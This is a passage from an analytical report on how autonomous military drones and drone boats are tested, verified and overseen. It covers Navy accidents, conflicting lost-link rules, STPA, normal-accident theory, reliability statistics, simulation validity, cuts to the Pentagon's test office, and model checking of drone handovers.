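After the June accident, the Navy held a safety stand-down and added procedures. According to Manson, the drone boats also gained a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their operating mode, and rival companies agreed to start sharing safety lessons. No comparable fix for the July collision appears to be public.

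The Navy also reorganised its drone programmes twice. In September 2025 its secretary, John Phelan, ordered them consolidated under a new office (Defense Daily, *SECNAV Establishes New Robotic And Autonomous Systems Program Office, Consolidating Portfolios*). In August 2026 the Navy removed the executive in charge, Rebecca Gassler, after eight months and created another post to correct years of "fragmented requirements" and dispersed accountability, according to Navy Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026). This diagnosis fits accidents in which different organisations supplied the boats, the software and the operators. But the Navy was also unhappy about slow deliveries, so it is hard to tell how much the accidents influenced the change.

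The Navy relieved Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the unit that buys drone boats, on 27 May 2025, before the June and July accidents. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Relieves PEO for Unmanned and Small Combatants* (2025) attributes the decision to a complaint that its inspector general had substantiated.

American forces have since used both types of boat. In July 2026, three Corsairs struck a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, in the first American combat use of sea drones. The same month, a GARC fired on a retired warship during an exercise off Hawaii. Operators ashore controlled the boat, according to EIN Presswire's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026), so the exercise is little evidence that such boats can coordinate on their own.

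### Two lost-link rules

Fallbacks can also conflict in the air. Suppose two of the drones over the wood come from different makers. Drone A searches at 60 metres and drone B at 100 metres. If A loses its link, it climbs to 120 metres and flies home. If B loses its link, it circles at its current height and waits for the link to return. Both rules are defensible. Climbing takes a drone clear of obstacles and may restore radio contact, while holding height makes its position easier for others to predict.

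A jammer now cuts both links, and A climbs through B's height at three metres a second. Suppose B is circling at 15 metres a second with a radius of 40 metres, and A comes up directly under the edge of the circle. The chance that they come within three metres of each other, both horizontally and vertically, is about one in seven.

The drones would normally avoid this by broadcasting their positions, but the jamming that triggers both fallbacks also blocks the broadcasts. One jammer can cut both links, so the fallbacks will coincide far more often than if the links failed independently.

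Either rule would be safe if both drones followed it. Two drones that hold their height stay 40 metres apart. Two that start climbing together at the same rate also stay 40 metres apart, provided that B's return height is 160 metres. The mixed pair is safe too if the drones swap starting heights, because the one that climbs is already on top, so a trial with A above B would not reveal the problem.

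Even if both drones follow the same rule, they may act at different times. If both climb after losing contact, but A waits five seconds first and B waits thirty, A will reach B's height after about 18 seconds, before B has started to climb.

### Standards for behaviour

Wallin's CNAS report, which opens with the two munitions that produce conflicting assessments of a vehicle, proposes a remedy for such mismatches. Existing technical standards mainly cover how machines communicate. Wallin wants the Pentagon to explore standards for how they behave around one another as well, such as how they automatically keep their movements and fire from conflicting. These behavioural standards would be the machine equivalent of the shared tactics and procedures that human operators learn.

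Wallin divides conflicts between autonomous systems into two classes and argues that both differ from conflicts between crewed platforms. One difference is that crews can improvise. Two pilots who lost their radios over the wood could look for each other and move apart, even if their manuals gave them incompatible instructions. A and B will follow their rules and collide unless their designers gave them a way to detect the coming collision.

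Wallin also places systems on a continuum of interoperability. This is more useful than a single pass mark because tasks demand different degrees of interoperability. Boats that patrol separate bays may need only to respect a boundary, whereas two drones watching one launcher have to coordinate their positions and timing. A buyer could pay for only the interoperability that a mission needs.

Standards could freeze designs too early. If the Navy had required every boat to stop when it lost its link, makers would have had to keep that behaviour even after learning that it is dangerous in a convoy. Standards could also come too late, because several services and their suppliers might need years to agree on a rule, while Swarm Forge wants packages ready for units within 90 days. Anduril argues similarly for rapid testing, saying that an 85 per cent solution now is better than a perfect one that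 arrives too late. A common rule is also easier for an enemy to exploit. If every drone climbs when it loses its link, the enemy can jam the links of drones in a wood and aim above the trees.

These objections are strongest against detailed standards. A standard could specify only what nearby machines need to rely on, such as a rule that a drone without a link must stay inside a height band assigned before take-off. Makers could choose and later change everything else, and commanders could vary the bands between missions to make them harder to predict. The maritime collision regulations have lasted for decades partly because they mostly govern how vessels behave around one another and leave the rest of the design open.

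Some of Wallin's other recommendations could take effect before any standard exists. The services would put someone in charge of interoperability, and makers would use common simulation tools, which should make their designs more compatible even without direct coordination. A shared simulator could expose the conflict between A and B as soon as someone tried A underneath, but not a situation that its builders had left out, such as a drone boat on a tow rope.

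### Analysing the towed boat

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such situations systematically. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it to find accidents that come from unsafe commands as well as from broken parts. The Department of Defense guidebook includes it among its methods for planning tests. Applied to the June accident as Manson describes it, the four steps look like this:

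1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses are an injured person and a sunk boat. The hazard is that a drone's engine drives it while it is still attached to another boat.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback they get. The operator on the dock sends commands to the drone, the lock permits or blocks autonomous mode, and the autonomy software controls the engine. The towboat's captain is in the most danger but cannot command the drone, and may not be able to see which mode it is in.
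3. Look for unsafe control actions, using the four questions in the table below.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The operator might select the wrong boat on a screen, for instance, or the software might treat the towboat as an ordinary obstacle because it has no information about the rope.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example while the drone is under tow |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it when it is dangerous | The software drives the drone away from the towboat |
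| Nobody gives it when it is needed | No stop command reaches the engine when the drone starts to move |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator disables the lock before the crew has released the rope |
| It ends too soon or goes on too long | The engine keeps running after the towboat has capsized |

The failure Manson describes could have happened with every part working. The lock opened when it received the command, and the software drove the boat away from a nearby object. Separate tests of the lock and the software could have shown both to be highly reliable.

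The analysis also helps in judging the repairs. The new button guards against the operator's mistake, and the display shows people nearby which mode the boat is in. But neither gives the towboat's captain a way to stop a drone that has already started moving. A remote engine cut-off would do that, and a quick-release hook would at least free the towboat.

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is, and it depends on analysts considering the right situations. An analyst who pictured the drone boats only on the open sea would have missed the tow. STPA is most useful when the analysts include people who launch, tow and recover the boats.

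### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have doubted that analysis could find every such interaction. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody planned or can readily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be rare.

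Perrow warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interactions. The two lost-link rules are an example, since each is a safety feature and together they cause the collision. Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems pose a dilemma for managers, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures, and an organisation cannot have both.

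In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to be exceptions, which they called high-reliability organisations. These included air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land aircraft on a crowded deck with relatively few serious accidents. Their crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported mistakes. Carriers normally ran on strict hierarchy, but in an emergency authority moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. This is a good answer to Perrow's dilemma because it shows that one organisation can switch between central control and improvisation.

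High-reliability theory is less convincing as a general answer to Perrow, because the organisations it studied were chosen for their good records and may partly have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's theory better, although none had led to an accidental nuclear war.

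The June accident supports parts of both theories. A rope, a distance rule and a mistaken command combined in a way that apparently nobody had foreseen, and the towboat's captain had no time to sort out the problem. But another captain improvised, and nobody was seriously hurt. A jammed group of drones has no captain to improvise, so the lessons of high-reliability organisations apply mainly to the people who build, test and launch the machines, and much less to the minutes when the machines are on their own. Even those people may find it harder to learn from experience than a carrier's crew, which can study thousands of similar landings, because a drone's software may change between missions.

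Perrow's theory is hard to test, since a long record without accidents does not show that none is coming. It is more useful as advice to designers, who can often loosen the coupling. At 22 knots, a boat 80 metres behind another has seven seconds to react if the one ahead stops, but a boat 500 metres behind has 44. Drones in separate height bands can keep different lost-link rules, as long as no rule takes a drone out of its band. But widely spaced boats and drones cover an area less densely and take longer to gather for an attack, so a commander in a hurry will be tempted to close the gaps.

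## What trials can and cannot demonstrate

Sending a group of drones on missions and counting the failures can settle modest claims about its reliability fairly quickly. Stricter claims take more missions than anyone could fly, and a good record may be a poor guide to how the group will perform against an enemy who behaves differently from the one in the trials.

### How many missions a claim needs

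Suppose a group completes each mission with probability R, and one mission's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then Rⁿ. To support a claim that reliability is at least R, testers usually choose n so that a group falling short of the claim would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck:

Rⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(R).

To demonstrate 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 299 missions without a failure (n = 298.1, rounded up). The confidence level means that a group less than 99 per cent reliable would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The probability that a group which passed is at least 99 per cent reliable also depends on how plausible that claim was before the test.

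| Claimed reliability | Missions without a failure | Time at four missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 8 days |
| 95% | 59 | 15 days |
| 99% | 299 | 75 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 2 years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | Over 20 years |

Testers could show in about two weeks that the ten drones over the wood achieve the required 95 successes in 100 missions. Showing that the group breaks its rules in at most one mission in 10,000 would take two decades.

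Each failure that testers allow lengthens the test. For a claim of 95 per cent reliability, they need 93 missions if they allow one failure and 124 if they allow two, and they have to choose the number allowed in advance. A group also needs to be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that is 99 per cent reliable would complete 59 missions without a failure only 55 per cent of the time.

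In June 2026 the American company Swarm Aero (2026) announced a 100 per cent hit rate from a naval exercise at Key West, Florida, where a single operator used its software to command several kinds of aircraft and vessel. The rate came from three shots. Three hits out of three show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true hit rate is at least 37 per cent (the solution of R³ = 0.05). The true rate may be far higher, but a weapon that hits half the time would hit with all three shots one time in eight. The company was also free to choose which results it announced.

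### What counts as one trial

Each mission by the whole group counts as one trial. If ten drones fly 30 missions together and nothing goes wrong, the group has completed 30 trials, which support a reliability figure of 90 per cent. A seller could overstate this as 99 per cent by counting 300 successful individual flights.

Drones that fly together run the same software and face the same weather and jammer, so the 300 flights are not 300 independent trials even of a single drone. A shared fault that disables all ten drones in 5 per cent of missions, like the bad software update considered earlier, has a 21 per cent chance of never appearing in 30 missions.

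Missions can also resemble one another. Thirty missions in one calm week, with the same crew and jammer setting, are closer to one long trial than to 30 separate ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding an unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. Suppose a group fails in 5 per cent of missions, and half of its failures are followed by a failure in the next mission. Its failures then come in clusters with long gaps between them, and its chance of completing 59 missions without a failure is 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the missions were independent.

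### The case against testing for very high reliability

Some requirements are far stricter than the bottom row of the table. Critical systems on civil airliners, for example, should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Two 1993 papers argue that software testing cannot demonstrate failure rates this low: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

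Butler and Finelli's argument runs as follows.

1. Software does not wear out. It handles a given input rightly or wrongly, but the outside world supplies the inputs unpredictably, so failures arrive as if at random and it makes sense to speak of a failure rate.
2. Measuring a failure rate directly takes about as long as the average time between failures. If a ten-hour mission may fail once in a billion times, that average is ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.
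3. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not save enough time. One experimental program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the removal of its first bug and on 0.08 per cent after the removal of its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.
4. Redundancy moves the problem elsewhere. If three versions of a program each failed once in a million runs, and did so independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers would have to show that joint failures are that rare, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and testers who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability hundreds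 of times over.
5. Engineers therefore have to lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up demonstrating it by experiment. "Neither option is very appealing," Butler and Finelli wrote.

The fourth premise relies partly on Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs share mistakes. The second premise is the hardest to dispute because it depends only on arithmetic.

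Littlewood and Strigini reach the same place by asking what a spotless record is worth. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten more hours, a 91 per cent chance of lasting 100 more, and an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To establish that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours, an observer must therefore see it run for a billion hours without a failure or have strong reasons for confidence before the trial begins.

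Debugging brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose nearly fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain may cause failures extremely rarely. In one set of large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Even a large force of drones might never encounter most of these bugs, unless an enemy finds out how to trigger them.

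### Prior evidence

Assessors usually start with some opinion, perhaps based on how similar drones have performed or how well the maker's earlier software turned out. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence is usually worth much. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12, or 92 per cent. An airliner needs far more confidence than that, though this much might be useful to the buyer of a cheap drone.

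Later work has made it easier to use partial knowledge. Bayesian methods normally require the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a statement such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". The method then uses the set of probabilities that fits the statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to driverless cars. An assessor who starts out fairly confident can use it to cut testing to a feasible amount, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

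A record from other conditions can also count as evidence, but for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than one traffic scenario in 10,000 in either period, and 90 per cent confident that the new season is no worse than the old. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the failure rate is below the target of one in 1,000. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raise this to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 extra scenarios in the new season would. Further driving in the old season hardly raises it.

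A trial record would count for even less when drones leave a test range for a war, because an assessor has no reason to believe that conditions there will be at least as favorable. Testers could try to make the trials harsher than the expected fighting, with heavier jamming and better decoys. The trial record would then still apply in the war, if the testers had guessed correctly what the fighting would be like.

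Old records are also less useful if they only count failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs which do not separate false alarms from misses can produce dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to read them cautiously. Separating the two takes work because a safe outcome after a safety monitor brakes a car does not show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. Similarly, when a drone breaks off an attack, someone has to find out what the target was.

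### Lower targets

Armed forces can also require less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from an enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that protect against faults. A buyer who accepts nine successful missions in ten needs only 29 trial missions without a failure. That success rate may be good enough if the drones are cheap and carry nobody.

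Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described accepting a lower requirement as a decision about acceptable risk, and thought this better than stretching technical evidence beyond what it can prove. They also clarified that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, because some readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at the British defence laboratory Dstl, took a similar middle position, arguing that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

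A drone's low price justifies a lower target for mission completion, but it doesn't make a wrongful attack any less harmful. Cheap drones also fly more often, and a force that breaks a rule in one mission out of 10,000 will break it about six times in 60,000 missions.

For this kind of failure, it can help to test one decision at a time. Butler and Finelli showed that testers could reach even a very strict target if the software decides rarely and each test runs quickly. A drone's steering software acts many times a second, but the drone identifies vehicles much less often. Suppose each mission passes 200 civilian vehicles. A limit of one false report in 10,000 missions then allows about one error in two million vehicles, and demonstrating it takes some six million vehicles without an error. The missions in the table would have passed just as many vehicles, but testing on photographs costs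 far less than flying. The saving disappears if the photographs repeatedly show the same few hundred lorries, or if they do not resemble what the drones will see.

### Billions of combinations

All these figures assume that the trial missions are a fair sample of the missions the group will fly. A group that completes 299 missions on clear days has shown 99 per cent reliability only on clear days. Test coverage, the share of operating conditions that the tests sample, is nearly always tiny for autonomous systems.

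Section 4.2.12 of the Department of Defense's guidebook lists what can vary: cloud, wind and sun angle, vegetation and snow, pedestrians and wildlife, enemy actions, and the number and roles of friendly units. The department estimates that the possible combinations could easily reach "billions to trillions". Just twelve factors with six settings each give 2.2 billion combinations, and testing them all at one a minute would take more than 4,000 years.

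Pilots face just as many combinations of conditions as autonomous systems do, but testers of a crewed aircraft can leave much of the adjustment to the pilot. Tests of an autonomous system also have to cover how well it adjusts. Trained AI models make this harder because there may be no physical theory that predicts their behaviour between two tested conditions.

Designed experiments, which the Department covers in section 5.1.2, reduce the number of runs by varying several factors at once according to a plan. Suppose testers want to know the effects of seven factors, such as jamming and darkness, each of which is either present or absent. Testing every combination would take 128 runs, but a standard design takes eight, with every factor present in half of them and every pair of factors present together in two. If jamming and darkness are each harmless alone but defeat the drones together,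 the eight runs could make some third factor look responsible. A sixteen-run design prevents that error, although testers may still blame the wrong pair. Such designs can completely miss accidents that require three or four unlucky circumstances, such as the one involving the drone boat under tow.

Boundary search (section 5.4.5) concentrates test runs where behaviour changes fastest. Software tries many conditions in simulation and narrows in on the boundaries between success and failure, which testers then check with real machines. For the ten drones over the wood, a search that varied the length of radio outages would soon expose the faulty five-minute limit in their fallback rule, provided that the simulation included the rule and the jamming that triggers it.

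In adversarial testing (section 5.3.5), people or software play the enemy and try to make the system fail. Of these methods, it comes closest to the actual problem. Its main weakness, as the Department acknowledges, is that its assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats.

The Department recommends combining these methods in cycles. Testers begin with large batches of cheap tests on single components, such as a camera and its recognition software, and use the results to choose a few conditions for expensive tests of the whole group. They learn little from conditions in which the software is sure to succeed or fail. Even so, the Department warns that testing components together may not reveal every emergent behaviour.

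Methods for finding hard cases do not by themselves produce an overall failure rate. If a group fails in 30 of 100 missions chosen for their difficulty, its failure rate on ordinary missions might still be 1 per cent. Testers can combine the two rates if they know how common hard missions are, which in war depends partly on the enemy. If one mission in 20 is hard, the overall rate is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1, or about 2.5 per cent.

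### An enemy who looks for the gaps

An enemy, unlike the weather, can study a drone's weaknesses. Suppose a group of drones always succeeds in 99 types of situation and always fails in one other, and that all 100 are equally common in the trials. The trials would correctly measure the group's reliability as 99 per cent. If the enemy discovers the situation in which the group fails and can bring it about in half of all missions, reliability falls to about 50 per cent, even though the drones have not changed.

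The enemy may discover the weakness quickly. The weak situation has a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 100 missions, and a group that fails in front of the enemy reveals a clue to the weakness. Human units that lose to a new trick usually try something else the next time, but every group with the same software will lose to it again until someone changes the software.

Trial results are still useful, because an enemy can create some conditions, such as jamming and decoys, but not others, such as fog or the angle of the sun. Testers could therefore average over the natural conditions and report the worst result among those that an enemy could create. For the drones over the wood, they might report "96 per cent in mixed weather, under the most damaging jamming we tried". That is more useful to an officer than a single average over all conditions, although a clever enemy will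 use methods that the testers did not try.

### When simulated missions count

A simulator can fly more missions in a night than a real group could in years, and the Department of Defense envisages trials over trillions of simulated scenarios. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that fast computers had made it easier to run enough tests. The concern then is whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each run succeeded, can be trusted.

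More simulated missions cannot rule out the possibility that the simulator leaves out something important. Suppose a million simulated missions produce no failures, which suggests a failure rate below three in a million. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator omits an effect that ruins one real mission in 100, the expected failure rate is at least 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. That is over 160 times as high, and running a billion more simulated missions would not change it.

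Before simulated missions count as evidence, testers need to check at least these things:

- **The software.** The simulator should run the same code as the drones. Some decision software works only at normal speed, so running it faster to save time may change what it does.
- **The sensors and surroundings.** Simulated cameras have to make the mistakes that real ones make in smoke or under trees.
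- **The links between members.** Simulated messages should arrive late and go missing in bursts, as real ones do under jamming.
- **The enemy.** Simulated opponents should react to the group, and preferably not always in the same way.
- **The scoring.** Someone has to check by hand that runs marked as successes were successes.

In section 5.1.3, the Department advises testers to compare the spread of simulated and live results as well as the average. A simulator that gives the right average time to find the launcher but never produces a very slow search will not show the missions that fail. The Department also prefers simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer, and it treats simulation as an addition to live testing, not a replacement.

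Comparing successes and failures is a slow way to validate a simulator, since testers need hundreds of live missions to notice a fault that ruins one mission in 100. Measurements taken during flight provide much more information, because a single mission may produce thousands of messages and position readings. Testers can check whether the delays and errors in this data follow the same pattern as in the simulator. This comparison validates the simulator only for the conditions tested in flight, so it cannot validate a simulated jammer unlike any on the range.

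### Updates and learning

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires any reliability claim to be based on tests that use the same version throughout. At four missions a day, 90 days of trials yield 360 missions, enough to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability if none fails. If the maker issues a new version every 30 days, each version gets 120 missions, which support a claim of only 97.5 per cent, again if none fails.

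Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. They saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed in their calculation and left updates to future work. Most updates presumably improve the software, so discarding all earlier results seems wasteful. A practical compromise is to repeat a standard set of tests after every change and fly new missions to test whatever the change could affect. In a group, that may include how the other members react.

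Systems that keep learning in the field are harder to assess through trials. The Department of Defense warns in section 4.2.11 that test results describe such a system only as it was when tested. Its example is a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change is barely perceptible and makes sense among fallen trees, but it could keep the vehicle off a dirt road. A system may also drift from its required performance, or forget its original training as new experience overwrites it. It most easily forgets the situations it meets least often, which may be the most important.

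Each member of a group can learn something different. Ten drones that passed the trials with identical software could be running ten different versions after their first week, and each may no longer behave as the others expect. Testers would then have to test the learning process as well as the software, by letting the group learn from many different weeks and seeing how badly it can go wrong. Sharing what the drones learn would keep them alike, but would also spread any lesson an enemy had planted. A buyer who wants trial results to stay valid can simply switch learning off during missions and test each new version before release. This slows adaptation, whereas Swarm Forge asks for faster adaptation.

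For these reasons, the Department expects testing to continue after units receive the machines (section 5.3.6), with regular monitoring and teams that try to make them fail. This is sensible and probably unavoidable, but it means soldiers will discover some of the failures.

### What recent trials measured

The British Army's eight weeks of experiments with eight aircraft are among the most relevant recent trials because the aircraft operate as a group. The Army had first assessed two competing designs, from the Saab company BlueBear and a consortium led by Applied Intuition, on representative battlefield tasks. Dstl described the experiments as successful and the setting as realistic, but its announcement omitted the number of missions, the share that succeeded and whether anyone jammed the links. Even if the group had flown four missions every working day without a failure, those 160 missions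 would support a reliability of only 98 per cent in the conditions of the trial. The Army may well hold better figures than it has released.

The Pentagon has published larger numbers for single drones. Its Drone Dominance Program aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 and chooses suppliers through contests called Gauntlets. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies in the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado. Officials said all 11 types tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometres.

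This is probably a real improvement, but the two figures count different things. A type of drone could be counted as reaching 15 kilometres if only one drone of that type did, while the earlier figure appears to count individual drones. Each type flew 81 sorties on average, enough to support a claim of 96 per cent reliability for a type that never failed. Officials did not publish how often the drones hit their targets. The contest compared one-way attack drones as individual weapons, so its results do not show that drones can cooperate. The Pentagon still plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners, which makes sense if it wants cheap weapons that work individually.

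Trustworthy success rates for coordinated drone groups in Ukraine do not appear to be public, although the war ought to supply the best evidence because drones there face an enemy who is trying hard to defeat them. Videos of strikes show hits but leave out failed attempts. Eighty filmed hits would mean an 80 per cent success rate if the unit launched 100 attacks, but 20 per cent if it launched 400. A useful record would list every launch, whether the drones were coordinating or flying under separate pilots, and the cause of each loss. Dstl concludes from the war that equipment has to adapt quickly. If so, even good figures from Ukraine would go out of date within months.

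### The Pentagon's test office

Because so little is published, it matters whether someone independent of the makers and buyers sees the full results. In the United States this is the job of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

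The test office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Even with the shorter list, the office's workload rose from about two programmes per authorised post to nearly four. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for buying weapons. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

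GAO also found gaps in the office's expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. For groups of drones, this may matter more than the overall numbers, since a tester who does not understand jamming could easily approve a trial in which the radios work better than they would in combat. GAO identified a risk but found no case of troops receiving a weapon with a defect that the office had missed. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and has defended accepting more risk when buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. That can be a good trade if units would otherwise fight with nothing better, but it relies on someone noticing the failures and correcting them.

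In August 2026 the Pentagon withdrew the office's public weapons-testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The withdrawal covered 25 years of annual reports, according to *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, Lebanon24's Arabic summary of a Responsible Statecraft article. The Pentagon moved the reports to a secure network, saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, because a list of failed tests would help an enemy find conditions that defeat the drones. But the reports had also let outsiders check sellers' claims. The Pentagon could have protected the details while still publishing how many missions each system flew and how many it failed.

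## Proofs, monitors and assurance cases

Trials would take decades to show that the ten drones break their rules in at most one mission in 10,000, but engineers can support this claim in other ways. Formal verification proves mathematically that a rule or program has a stated property. Runtime assurance adds a trusted monitor that overrides the main software before it breaks a limit. An assurance case is a structured argument that links all the evidence to a claim. Each method depends on assumptions that may not hold under battlefield uncertainty.

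| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A model of the group never breaks a stated rule | The model includes everything that matters | Late messages, deception or unforeseen events that the model leaves out |
| Runtime assurance | A machine stays within a stated limit, whatever its main software does | The monitor has good enough information, and a safe manoeuvre exists | Missing or late reports, sensor errors, false signals |
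| Assurance case | Nothing by itself, but it shows what a claim depends on | Its authors have found the ways the claim could fail | Situations nobody foresaw |

### Checking every state of a handover

Tests sample what a system might do, while formal verification aims to cover every possibility, as the Department of Defense explains in section 5.3.4 of its guidebook. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, a program builds a simplified model of the system and examines every state the model can reach.

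Suppose drone A is watching the launcher and wants drone B to take over. A sends a request. When B receives it, B starts watching and sends a confirmation. A leaves when the confirmation arrives, and otherwise keeps watching and repeats the request. The model records whether A is watching, whether B is watching, and which message is on its way, if any. That makes 2 × 2 × 3, or 12, combinations. If A starts out watching alone and the link can lose any message, the model can reach only six of them:

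| A | B | Message on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Not watching | None |
| Watching | Not watching | Request |
| Watching | Watching | Confirmation |
| Watching | Watching | None |
| Watching | Watching | Request |
| Gone | Watching | None |

At least one drone is watching the launcher in every row, so the rule keeps the launcher watched no matter how many messages are lost. If A left as soon as it sent the request, the checker would find a state in which neither drone was watching and list the steps that led to it. Under the original rule, the checker would also find that A may never leave, because the link could lose every message. To prove that the handover eventually happens, engineers have to assume that some messages arrive.

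This model allows only one message in transit at a time, so it misses a failure that can occur on slow links. Suppose A repeats its request, B confirms twice, and the second confirmation is delayed. A leaves after the first. Later B hands the launcher back, and A asks B to take over again. The link loses this request, but the old confirmation arrives, and A leaves with nobody watching the launcher. Numbering the handovers would prevent this. The model also has no state for a crashed drone, so it cannot show what happens if B crashes after A has gone. The proof is still correct, but it covers only drones that never crash and a link that never delivers old messages.

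### Proofs for groups of any size

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the group. If one drone can be in 100 states, ten drones can be in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) reports that efficient model checkers can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. A capacity of 10¹⁵ states is enough for seven such drones, and 100 times that capacity would be enough for only one more.

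They avoid this growth by finding a cutoff, a group size for which a proof also covers every larger group. Their method requires identical members with a finite number of states. At each step, either one member acts alone or all members take the same action together. Under these restrictions, the cutoff equals the number of members mentioned in the property being proved. A claim about any two robots can therefore be proved by checking a group of two, because extra robots cannot interfere with the pair and can always join a shared action by copying one of them.

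In their example, each robot moves along its own track and should stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor may be wrong by one position, so it stops when the sensor reads 3 or more. Robots that are still moving advance in step. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted to prove that a stopped robot can be certain that every other robot is within the target positions. With 90 robots, an ordinary model checker had not finished building the model after an hour. Checking two robots took less than 0.1 seconds and was enough to prove this for every group size. The same method showed that a stopped robot cannot be certain that the others have stopped, because their sensors may give different readings.

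No method can do this for every kind of group, since the general problem is undecidable. The restrictions also exclude much of what military drones do. They exclude the handover, because one drone sends a message to one other, and a swarm from several vendors, because its members are not identical. Other methods have different restrictions. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents a way to check whether any number of agents could reach an unsafe state, using the example of a robot swarm attacking a position defended by a robot cannon.

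### Groups with neural controllers

People wrote the rules in these examples. A neural network is much harder to verify because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers. One approach is to train a second function alongside the controller as a certificate of safety. A barrier function h gives every situation a number, which is zero or more if the situation is safe. In the simplest version, the verifier has to prove that

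dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some positive α.

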